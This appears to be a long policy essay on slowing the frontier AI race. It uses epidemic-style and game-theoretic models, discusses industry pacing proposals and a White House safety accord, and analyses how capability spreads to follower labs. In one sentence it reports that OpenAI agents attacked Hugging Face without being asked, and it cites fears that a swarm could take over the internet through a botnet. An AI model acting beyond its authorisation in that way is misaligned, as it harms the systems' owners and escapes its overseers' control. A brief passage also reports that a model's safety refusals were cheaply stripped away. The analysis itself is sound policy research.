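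A brake may also limit only some of what a bloc does. Suppose a rule limits A's response to its own advances, for example by restricting the use of AI in A's research, but leaves A free to match B's advances. By Shuai and colleagues' formulas, the cut must then be 64 percent instead of 41. If B's own factor is 0.9, even a complete cut doesn't stop the race, because steps within B and exchanges between the blocs are enough to keep it going.

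Limiting only what passes between the blocs, perhaps through secrecy, cannot work in the original example because A's activity sustains itself without B. It can work when neither bloc sustains itself. If A's own factor were 0.8, the two blocs would still be supercritical together, but reducing each bloc's effect on the other by 42 percent would restrain the race.

### Telling whether the others could go on alone

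The condition on B is hard to check from outside, as bovine tuberculosis in cattle and badgers shows. The disease passes between the two species, and *Eliminating bovine tuberculosis in cattle and badgers* explains that a study of one species that does not account for the other credits the first with infections that passed through both. Such a study measures the equivalent of A's number, not A's own factor. Published estimates of new infections per infection range from 1.01 to 4.9 for cattle and from 1.025 to 1.35 for badgers, but values above 1 in such studies do not show that either species could sustain the disease alone. If both numbers are finite and apply to the same area, neither species could.

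*Community Epidemiology Framework for Classifying Disease Threats* describes cases in which heavy exposure from outside makes an infection look established in a species that could not maintain it on its own. The best control strategy for such a species is completely different from the one for a species that can maintain the infection. An AI bloc that builds on the leader's results could easily be mistaken in the same way for one that advances independently.

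*Identifying Reservoirs of Infection* mentions a decisive test, fencing off a population to see whether the disease disappears from it. If it does, the infection was coming from outside. The equivalent for AI would be to cut a bloc off from everyone else's papers, models and staff, but no major AI developer works in such isolation. How quickly developers have caught up with one another is some evidence, but that speed reflects both copying and independent work.

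### A brake that strengthens the other bloc

So far, we have assumed that B's own factor stays fixed while A brakes. In practice, researchers who can't do the work they want in A may move to B, and investors may follow them. Kuniya describes epidemiological models for people who move between groups, but the formula above is enough to show a simple version of the effect.

If B's own factor again starts at 0.7 but rises by 0.02 for every ten percentage points cut from A's responses, the cut needed to hold the race rises from 41 to 50 percent, at which point B's factor is 0.8. If the factor rises by 0.03 for every ten points, the cut has to be 64 percent. At 0.04, no cut is enough. A moderate cut does too little because the rise in B's factor offsets much of A's restraint, and a cut of 75 percent or more raises B's factor to at least 1, so B would keep going without A.

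These figures are invented, and the real movement of people and money might be much smaller. But they show that a brake can be self-defeating even if everyone complies with it. They also suggest that whoever imposes a brake should consider where the restrained people and money will go, since a rule that kept them idle or moved them into safety research would avoid the problem.

The effect could also run the other way. Richardson said his equations describe what people would do "if they did not stop to think", and a government that does think might respond to a rival's restraint by restraining itself. If A's brake led B to lower its own factor from 0.7 to 0.5, the cut needed in A would fall from 41 to 32 percent. I would not count on this in a race driven by mistrust, but the mathematics allows it.

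### Limits of the calculation

The nearest thing to a measured factor for an AI race is the 0.41 implied by METR's estimate for Anthropic, which covers only AI's help inside one company. The effects between rivals are even harder to measure, because a company that releases a model soon after its competitor may have been planning to do so anyway. The percentages in the table are therefore useful for comparing brakes but not for setting a legal limit.

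The models are also linear, so each step sets off the same average number of further steps no matter how many came before. In a real race, the factors could rise as AI takes over more of the research, depending partly on *r*, and the cut needed would rise with them.

Stopping a race may also take a stronger brake than preventing one. In *The pluses and minuses of R0*, Roberts (2007) describes disease models in which an established infection persists even after its factor falls below 1. In one of them, people who have recovered catch the disease more easily than people who never had it. Once the factor passes 1, infections jump to a high level, stay high when it returns to just below 1, and disappear only after it falls further. An AI race could behave this way if companies that have already hired the staff and built the data centres respond to rivals more readily than they did before.

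Nonlinearity could also help. Smith cites work on arms races with increasing returns, which may have both a high and a low resting level, and arms control might move a race from the high level to the low one. A strong brake might then be needed only temporarily.

Even when a brake works, steps from outside the chain reaction, such as people's own ideas, still set off others. If A cuts its responses by half, more than the required 41 percent, each outside step in A still leads to 20 steps in total, including itself, and 13 of those are in B. If both blocs cut their responses by half, the total falls below four.

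## One company slows down alone

A single company is the smallest group a control measure can restrain, and it can slow down without anyone's permission. In September 2026 the head of a leading AI company called for a slowdown, and the response shows how far a company is willing to go by itself.

### The call to pace the frontier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked to. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

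He thinks calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Today's models are worth studying, and he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

1. AI companies give outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, to check that they keep their safety commitments.
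2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for other companies. Amodei calls this step the key to verifying any promise to slow down, but evaluators don't slow development themselves. The limits on speed come in the second step, which needs the other companies to take part.

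Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that he agreed about pacing and would also admit evaluators, as quoted in Reece's *Pacing the frontier* (2026). Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and two days later President Trump called the premise a "sick conspiracy", according to Grech's *Dario Is Right* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the call, but more cautiously, according to Goertzel's *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (2026). Neither Altman nor Musk offered to slow down first.

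Anthropic had already explained why it wouldn't either. A pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is", the company said, without creating the wider deliberation that it thought was missing, as quoted in Downes' commentary *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). OpenAI's experience gives this some support. It paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face attack, Axios reported, and by early September it had still released GPT-6 Astra, which its promoters called a "generational leap". An agreement among the companies has its own problem, since antitrust law restricts deals between competitors and might forbid even a coordinated, verified pause, as Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

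A different objection is that a company profiting from the race shouldn't set its speed. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning at the time. In his newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he adds that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. The sale raised $81 billion in November, according to Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

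### A six-week delay

Anthropic went further later that month. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei again rejected stopping or pausing AI as infeasible and undesirable, but he announced new measures that Anthropic was taking alone. One was to delay its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes him calling this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

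The delay probably sets capabilities back by much less than six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland of the AI Futures Project reports a median estimate that it pushes back dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though his team thinks the estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues, so the company will have better methods when pretraining starts.

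Anthropic also plans to try a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new model for AI research. Lifland estimates that if the company kept doing this throughout the takeoff period, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. So a two-week interruption to the loop in which AI improves AI may achieve more than a six-week interruption to one training run. Either delay slows the frontier only if Anthropic is in the lead and no rival uses the time to overtake it.

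Amodei's case for acting alone rests more on the example it sets than on the time it gains. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in it. He calls this a "race to the top". This could plausibly spread practices that are easy to copy, and Altman did promise to match the evaluators within hours. It seems less likely to spread a slowdown, because a rival would have to value attracting cautious recruits more than the chance to take the lead. Amodei concedes that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence but also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad trade-off because Anthropic's racing induces other companies to race too.

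### Why a lab that fears catastrophe still races

Even a company that feared catastrophe could have good commercial reasons not to slow down alone. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) works out how strong those reasons would be for three identical labs during the takeoff period.

Each lab chooses a fixed share of its compute to spend on making AI more capable. It spends another 5 percent of its compute on safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. If all three labs spend 50 percent on capability research, the takeoff period lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the value of all three.

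Slowing down helps because safety research continues in the meantime. In the model, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level of capability to 36 percent of what it would otherwise be. But a slower lab also spends longer operating AI models that are already dangerous. If safety research achieved nothing, delay would only add to the danger, and the labs would have no safety reason to slow down, even together. Amodei raised this issue about a pause in 2023, when he couldn't see what researchers would do with the extra time.

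Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, which is the sum of the monthly risks. For example, a hazard of 1 percent a month adds up to 12 percent over a year, which means about an 11 percent chance of catastrophe. When all three labs are racing, one further month of delay by all of them would cut the cumulative hazard by 8.3 percent.

Now consider one lab deciding whether to delay by a month on its own. The delay has two costs:

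- Its profits arrive a month later, which costs it 0.25 percent of their value.
- It falls behind in the contest for commercial leadership, a prize worth three times as much as a lab without it. A month's head start improves a lab's odds against each rival by about 8 percent. Losing a month lowers the lab's chance of winning from 33.3 percent to about 31.7 percent, which costs it another 2.5 percent of what it expects to earn.

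The total cost is 2.75 percent. In return, the lab reduces the danger from its own work, which is only a third of the industry's. Its rivals benefit as much as it does, but it has no commercial reason to count their benefit. It will therefore accept the delay only if a month's delay by all three labs would cut the hazard by at least three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent. Gan calls this threshold the hurdle, and the general formula is:

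hurdle = *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

*N* is the number of labs, *r* the monthly discount rate (0.25 percent), *κ* the effect of a month's head start on the odds (7.5 percent), and *π* the prize's share of the industry's total value (one half).

Under a common rule, all three labs delay together, so no lab falls behind and the whole industry becomes less dangerous. The only cost is that profits arrive later, so the hurdle is 0.25 percent, about one thirty-third of the racing hurdle. Each month of delay achieves less than the one before, and the labs would keep slowing until another month was worth only 0.25 percent. They would then spend 0.06 percent of compute on capability research, take 69 months instead of 18, and face a 6 percent chance of catastrophe.

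The share has to be that small because cutting research compute slows progress much less than proportionally. A lab that cuts its research compute to a quarter still progresses at half its previous speed, and the labs' total compute doubles every six months however they use it. Cutting the research share from 50 to 25 percent delays the end of the takeoff period by only four months. If a common rule could impose a delay of at most a year, the best shared limit would leave the risk at 47 percent.

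### When one lab almost stops

Gan then holds one lab to a lower research share and lets its two rivals choose the shares that suit them best. In every case, the labs start with a research share of 50 percent and a risk of 75 percent.

| Research share of the lab that slows | Rivals' research share | Risk if one lab slows | Risk if all three adopt the same share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
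| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

One lab's restraint achieves 27 to 30 percent of what the same restraint would achieve if it bound every lab. Most of that comes from the lab's own inactivity. For example, using the model's formula and figures, the risk would still have fallen to 61 percent if the rivals had stayed at 50 percent. The rivals' slowdown reduces the risk by only four more points.

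The effect on the race's speed is even smaller. At 35 percent research, the two rivals reach the end of the takeoff period after about 20 months instead of 18. So if one of three leading labs almost stops, it delays the frontier by about two months, which is far too little to restrain the race.

By the same formulas, the lab that almost stops finishes about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize drops from a third to about 1 percent. Although everyone is more likely to survive, that lab's expected value falls by about a fifth. Each rival's expected value roughly doubles, because the rival is both safer and more likely to win. Under a common rule, each of the three labs would have more than three times the expected value it has when they race. A lab can therefore strongly favor a common rule and still refuse to slow down first.

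One lab's restraint can also make its rivals speed up. When one lab slows down, each rival's chance of winning rises above a third. An extra month's lead then changes a rival's chances more, because its odds are closer to even, where a lead makes the most difference. But the rival also has more to lose from a catastrophe, so the same gain matters less to it. When all labs are going at nearly the same speed, rivals slow down if the ratio of the prize to a lab's value without it is greater than *N*(*N* − 2), and speed up if it is smaller.

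That threshold is zero for two labs, so a rival always slows at least a little. For three labs it is 3, exactly the ratio Gan assumes, so a slight easing by one lab makes no difference to the others, and only a large cut makes them slow down. The threshold rises to 8 for four labs and 15 for five. When there are many labs, one that eases off slightly is likely to make its rivals go faster, unless the prize is far larger than everything else.

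### How much of this is measured

The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and the size of the prize is an assumption, so none of the main inputs are measurements. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend 50 percent of compute on research, and sets the strength of the contest to produce that figure. The model therefore can't show that real labs race because they are competing for a prize. It shows that, given the other assumptions, impatience and the danger that labs ignore would explain only 0.75 of the 8.3 percent, so something else would have to explain the rest.

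The results depend heavily on how dangerous AI is. When Gan lowers the risk at full speed to 25 percent, a common rule reduces it to 3.8 percent. A racing lab's hurdle is then 1.7 percent, about 7 times the hurdle under the common rule, compared with 33 times at the higher risk. Gan doesn't repeat the test of one lab's restraint for this case. By the same illustrative calculation as before, one lab's near-stop would cut the risk from 25 to about 18.5 percent if its rivals didn't react.

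Labs would spend more than half their compute on research even with no prize to win, as long as the risk was below about 12 percent. The median estimate of the risk in surveys of AI researchers is 5 to 10 percent, but these estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff, which would presumably raise them.

The model may also understate the effect of restraint because it assumes that each lab builds only on its own discoveries. If rivals depended on the leader's results, they would slow down when it did, whatever their incentives.

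The labs also choose their research shares only once, so a lab can't offer to stay slow for as long as its rivals do, or threaten to speed up if they cheat. Real companies can do both, which could change the outcome.

### When profit-seeking companies pace themselves

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can react to each other. At every moment, each firm chooses its speed, from a complete pause to a maximum. The safe level of capability rises steadily, at a fraction *g* of the firms' maximum speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below that level. Above it, a disaster may strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits.

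A firm's profits grow at a rate *α* from its own progress and shrink at a rate *β* from its rival's. Racing means going faster than the safe level rises, by 1 − *g*. If both firms race, each gains (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) in profit growth compared with both keeping to the safe level. If one firm holds back while its rival races, it gives up (1 − *g*)*α*. These two amounts divide the possibilities into three regions, depending on the rate of disaster that the firms would face by racing:

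- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the danger is too small to outweigh the profits. Both firms race, and no promise to keep pace with safety would last.
- Between the two amounts, both firms would rather pace than race, but either outcome can sustain itself. If each expects the other to race, they race.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, the danger is so great that a firm in the lead would rather slow down, at least briefly, even if its rival never did. Racing regardless of the circumstances no longer makes sense, while pacing does.

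A company's example could matter most in the middle region. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1 and the danger is 0.9. A leader that paces until a determined rival catches up, and then races, earns only 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start, but even that small loss is enough to make it race. If it expects its rival to slow down after catching up, it paces instead. On this account, the leaders' public agreement in September could be useful if it changed what they expected of one another, even though none of them had yet slowed down.

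In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends only on the most capable AI, whereas in Gan's every lab adds to it. A pause by a follower therefore makes nobody safer. A pause by the leader lowers the danger for a while, but the effect lasts only if the rival catches up and then stops racing. The leader has to give up its whole lead to find out whether the rival will stop.

If AI is already far above the safe level, the leader loses too much by waiting for safety to catch up, so it races on even when the danger is high enough to make pacing possible. This may be the situation now. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, Axios reported.

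The firms in this model also know how dangerous AI is, but real executives disagree about it. A company that underestimates the danger will behave as if it were in the first region, and self-interest can restrain it only after it changes its mind.

### Hidden progress

Pacing also depends on each firm knowing what the other is doing. AI companies use models internally before releasing them, and some of these models are far more capable than any public one. Axios reported that days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI revealed that a stronger, unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

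Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay between developing a model and deploying it. Each firm promises to pace as long as its rival appears to, and to race forever if it discovers that the rival has cheated. With a delay of length *L*, a firm that cheats can race undetected for that long and build a lead of *L*(1 − *g*), which is permanent by the time its rival responds. In the middle region, pacing therefore lasts only if the delay is below some limit. In the most dangerous region, it can last with any delay, because a firm would want to keep to the safe level whatever its rival did.

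Within the middle region, too, pacing can survive more secrecy when the danger is greater. For example, with the same thresholds of 0.5 and 1 and a danger that stays constant above the safe level, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a longest survivable delay about seven times as long when the danger is 0.9 as when it is 0.6.

This makes Anthropic's first step more valuable than it first appears. Evaluators inside a company can reveal its progress before it deploys anything, so rivals can learn of it sooner and there is less to gain from cheating. But this works only if the evaluators tell rivals or the public how capable the internal models are. Reporting only on safety practices would not have this effect.

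### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Five of the companies develop AI (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI), and the sixth is the chip company Nvidia. Each company agreed to four layers of oversight: internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team to make sure the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board.

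The agreement is voluntary, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), though Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that it was described as "morally binding". It has no penalties and no limit on how fast anyone develops AI. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

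In Gan's model, the Accord doesn't slow the race, because a lab that delays by a month still loses as much ground to its rivals as before. The audits could reduce the danger by making labs work harder on safety, but the labs would partly offset this by doing more research. Suppose every lab raised the share of its compute used for safety from 5 to 25 percent. Research would be less dangerous, so the labs would raise its share from 50 to 75 percent, leaving less compute for customers. The risk would fall from 75 to 54 percent. If there were also a common limit on research, the risk would fall to 4 percent.

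A reduction of 21 percentage points would still be a great achievement for a voluntary agreement. The calculation may also understate the Accord's benefit because Gan doesn't model monitoring, which might catch a dangerous model that extra safety research would have missed. Audits could also help companies trust one another to slow down, but the Accord doesn't require anyone to publish the results.

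The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. Karpf points out that penalties give bank supervisors their power. Anthropic's own evaluators have no such penalties, and a law would supply them. But a law that copied the four layers exactly would still let each company choose its speed.

### Publishing everything

Gan finds one arrangement that would remove the incentive to race without limiting any lab's speed. If every lab immediately published all its capability findings, all of them would always work from the same frontier. No lab could get ahead, so research would no longer improve a lab's chance of winning the prize. Each lab's research would also move all the labs forward together, so it would bring that lab the same fraction of the industry's danger as of the industry's progress. Each lab would then weigh danger against progress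 as someone setting a common rule for all the labs would, and the hurdle would fall to 0.25 percent.

Removing the prize for speed would achieve most of this reduction on its own. If speed made no difference to who won, labs with separate frontiers would cut research to 0.33 percent of compute, and the risk would fall to 12 percent. Sharing the frontier as well would cut research further, to 0.06 percent.

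This result is odd because publication is usually thought to speed up research. The model leaves out most of that effect by averaging the labs' research instead of adding it up, so three labs that pool their findings advance no faster than one. Labs could offset the gain from pooling by doing less research, but they would want to only if they took the danger seriously.

In practice, publication would also fall short of the ideal. A lab that published after three months would keep a three-month head start, which by Gan's figures improves its odds against each rival by about 25 percent. Any research the lab kept secret would give it a reason to race again, and publication provides no way to detect such research. Companies are currently disclosing less, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's report show.

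The most serious limit is that published findings reach everyone. In the model, the three labs slow down because each would lose its whole business in a catastrophe and none can get ahead. A foreign developer, or a domestic one that kept its own work private, could secretly build on everything they published. Gan leaves out foreign rivals and notes that sharing only among domestic labs would require some way to keep the findings from those rivals.

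## How capability reaches developers outside the brake

A developer can get another company's advances without waiting for the company to publish them. It can download a finished model, train on the model's answers, steal the model, or hire the people who built it. According to the argument from diffusion, these channels mean that a brake on the leaders achieves little, because other developers already have, or can soon get, most of what the leaders know.

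*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which nobody can build without plutonium or enriched uranium. A few governments can therefore control who gets them. AI has no equivalent ingredient, though chips come closest. People can copy technical knowledge without limit, and companies make money by spreading their models widely. If slightly older open models are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, restraining a few companies at the cutting edge will do little to limit how people use AI.

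This argument applies better to the use of AI than to the race. The frontier doesn't move when a thousand more companies get a year-old capability. Diffusion defeats a brake only if it helps unrestrained developers advance past the point where the leaders stopped.

### Five channels

Capability reaches outside developers fastest through downloads. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and when a developer publishes them, anyone with enough chips can run or modify the model the same day. They don't get the training data or the experience of building the model. A government can ban future releases, but nobody can recall the copies already made.

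The safeguards built into an open-weight model can be removed cheaply. On 20 November 2026, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report on Chinese open-weight models. One of its examples is the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu, whose refusal rate was lowered from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent for an estimated $4,400, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

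Most of the capability that currently reaches other developers through open weights comes from the followers. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, according to Epoch AI, and the leading American companies keep the weights of their best models private. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) found that most Chinese labs publish theirs, and that developers had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models alone. A pause by American companies would therefore leave this channel open. China's government is best placed to close it, and has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models.

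Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. The copier learns how the original responds to the questions it asks, but not how the original was trained, and it still needs its own base model and chips. Distillation can begin the day a model goes on sale. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, the White House science office warned in April 2026 of industrial-scale campaigns to distill American models through proxy accounts, and the office's director said in July that the Chinese company Moonshot AI may have run a covert platform to do this. In September three US security agencies concluded that six leading Chinese developers had run such campaigns.

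American companies can check their customers more carefully and block suspicious accounts. Keeping a model internal is more reliable, because outsiders can't train on answers they never see. But if a company stops developing new models and keeps selling its existing ones, outsiders can keep copying models that are no longer improving.

Published research gives other developers methods, but turning a method into a better model can take months, skilled people and a lot of compute. Secrecy can close this channel for future discoveries. However, Chinese labs publish much of their code, so if a rule stopped only American labs from publishing, American labs could still learn from Chinese ones. Secrecy also can't hide that a capability is possible once a company sells a product that has it.

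A follower that stole the leader's weights would catch up immediately, however far behind it had been, even if the leader had never released the model. Better security is the only brake that addresses theft directly. A limit on development doesn't protect a model that already exists, and it may make the model more worth stealing, because a stolen copy stays at the frontier for as long as the leader is stopped.

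Staff who change employers take unwritten knowledge with them, such as which experiments failed and how to rescue a training run that is going wrong. The new employer gains this knowledge as soon as they start, and it loses value as methods change. Noncompete agreements could slow the transfer, but California, where several of the leading companies are based, generally doesn't enforce them. A brake can also increase the transfer by driving researchers away.

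### Chinese models in American products

The House committees studied three American companies that use Chinese models. Bot Mutiny reports that Airbnb runs modified versions of Qwen for customer support, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day. DoorDash told the committees that it had deployed 25 Chinese model families at a cost of at least $5,000 each. It could replace most of them almost immediately, but replacing one could take up to six months.

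The third company, Anysphere, makes the coding tool Cursor. It built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi and said the result was on par with leading American systems at a lower cost, according to Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). The public learned that the base model was Kimi only after an independent developer identified it.

The committees called these cases "illustrative, not exhaustive". Fortune (2026) also reported that Thomson Reuters has adapted Qwen to review documents, a job that Anthropic's Claude used to do, and that the legal technology company Harvey has built a model on Kimi K3. Over the preceding year, Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads from the leading repository of open models. In a ranking the committees consulted, the highest-ranked American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.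 *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees attribute this to the Chinese models being cheap, easy to customise and good enough.

Most of this use has little direct effect on the race. A support assistant at Airbnb doesn't advance the frontier, and neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer, so their use didn't fund more Chinese research. Composer 2 matters more because Anysphere produced a competitive coding model without having to train a base model, and coding models speed up AI research. A brake that covered only companies training large models from scratch would miss developers like Anysphere.

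### How far behind

Analysts usually measure how far a model lags the frontier by counting the time since the frontier first reached that model's current score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used this method on 3 December 2026 and put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier (the best models with private weights) and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

In May, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January, on an index that combines many benchmarks. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that this was slightly longer than in October 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models, open or closed, have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

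Specialised tests tend to show longer lags. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3, from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), had the hacking and other cyber skills that closed frontier models had 6 to 7 months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute had estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months in August, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* shows that in September open models were about seven months behind at reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

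The measured lag also depends on whether the benchmark questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by 4 to 6 months on public questions but 8 to 10 months on private ones. The private figure is probably the better guide to general ability, because developers can't train on questions they haven't seen.

The House chairmen wrote that it is no longer safe to assume a six-month lag in critical areas, particularly cybersecurity. They cited an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Barry's figure for GLM-5.3 is a month or two longer than that five-month gap.

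A lag of only a few months can also mean a large gap in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model already scored 60. The gap was smaller by October, when Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55, ahead of three leading American models at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

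GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are more significant than DeepSeek R1, the Chinese model that caused similar excitement in January 2025. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas the two newer models can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. Still, measurements that compare only released models understate how far open models lag, because the leading companies have stronger models they haven't released.

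### When the leader stops

These lags don't measure how long a follower would take to catch up if the leader stopped. To estimate that time, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) divides the follower's progress into two parts. The follower's own research closes a fixed amount of the gap each month. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap, because there is less to copy as the follower gets closer.

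Let *G* be the gap in capability, *a* the monthly progress from the follower's own research, and *δ* the share of the gap that copying closes each month. After the leader stops, the gap shrinks at a rate of *a* + *δG*. If it was *G*₀ when the leader stopped, the follower catches up after

*T* = ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *δ*, where *u* = *δG*₀ ÷ *a*

The quantity *u* is the amount of progress that the follower was getting from copying for each unit it got from its own research.

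The raw lead is how long ago the leader stood where the follower stands now. If the follower was keeping pace, it was moving at *a* + *δG*₀, so the raw lead is *G*₀ ÷ (*a* + *δG*₀) months. Dividing the catch-up time by the raw lead gives

catch-up time ÷ raw lead = (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *u*

Without copying, this ratio is 1, and a follower six months behind needs six months to catch up. The ratio rises as the follower depends more on copying.

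Gan takes a raw lead of six months and a catch-up time of twelve months from judgments by the AI Futures Project. The ratio of catch-up time to lead is then 2, which requires a *u* of about 3.9. The follower therefore gets 3.9 units of progress from the leader for every unit from its own research, or about 80 percent of its total progress.

If the gap is set at 100 points, the follower gains 16.7 points a month before the leader stops, 3.4 from its own research and 13.3 from copying. Three months after the stop, the gap is 59 points. After six months, when the follower would have caught up at its original speed, 31 points remain and it is gaining only 7.5 a month. It catches up after twelve months and, with nothing left to copy, then advances at 3.4 points a month, a fifth of its original speed.

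Diffusion therefore both helps and hinders a brake. Without any copying after the stop, this follower would need 30 months to reach the old frontier instead of 12, so copying removes most of the delay that the leader's restraint would otherwise cause. But a follower that gets most of its progress from the leader can't keep up that speed alone. The frontier stands still for a year and then moves at a fifth of its former pace. If the leader slowed to a fifth of its speed instead of stopping, this follower would never overtake it.

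Closing the channels would help, but partial measures add only a modest delay. In Gan's fuller model, where the follower's own research speeds up as its compute and capability grow, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. The follower closes the last part of the gap mostly through its own research, which secrecy doesn't affect.

The 80 percent figure is calculated from the assumption that catching up would take a year, not measured, so it can't be evidence for that assumption. With the same formula, a catch-up time of seven months would imply that only 27 percent of the follower's progress came from the leader. If the catch-up time stays at twelve months, a raw lead of four months implies 94 percent, and one of eight months implies 58 percent.

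In the fuller model, Gan also varies how much the follower copies while keeping it six months behind:

| Share of progress copied from the leader | Follower's own research capacity, relative to the leader's | Months to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 |
| None | 0.71 | 6.0 |
| None | 1.00 | 4.4 |

The follower in the top row is very weak. On its own, it does only as much research as the leader could do with 1.7 percent of the leader's compute. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute, used equally well, would have a research capacity of about 0.32 (the square root of a tenth, under Gan's assumption about returns to compute). That puts it between the second and third rows, with a catch-up time of roughly eight or nine months. If the leading Chinese developers have at least that much compute, a pause would probably gain less than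 a year.

### Copying or keeping pace

A follower that stays a steady distance behind the leader may be copying, or it may be doing its own research at the same speed. The two cases look different once the leader speeds up. Suppose the leader in the 100-point example doubled its speed. A year later, a copier would still be six months behind, because it would have had more to copy. A follower relying entirely on its own research, at an unchanged speed, would be nine months behind and falling further back.

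METR's estimate that Anthropic has doubled its pace makes it possible to test whether open-weight developers are copying the leader. They were about three months behind in December and showed no sign of falling further back, which is consistent with copying. But it is too early to conclude much, because followers that copy and followers that don't would be only about a month apart six months after the leader sped up. Open-weight developers may also have sped up on their own by using AI in their research.

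A crackdown on copying would be a better test. If American companies halved how fast a follower could copy them and kept up their own pace, the copier's lag would gradually double from six months to twelve, while the independent developer's lag would stay the same. The September warning about distillation could lead to such a crackdown, though the crackdown would affect only one of the five channels.

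Evidence that a developer distils American models doesn't show how much it depends on them. The House committees found that "much" of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. "Much" could mean 80 percent or 40 percent, and in Gan's model catch-up time differs by more than four months between the two.

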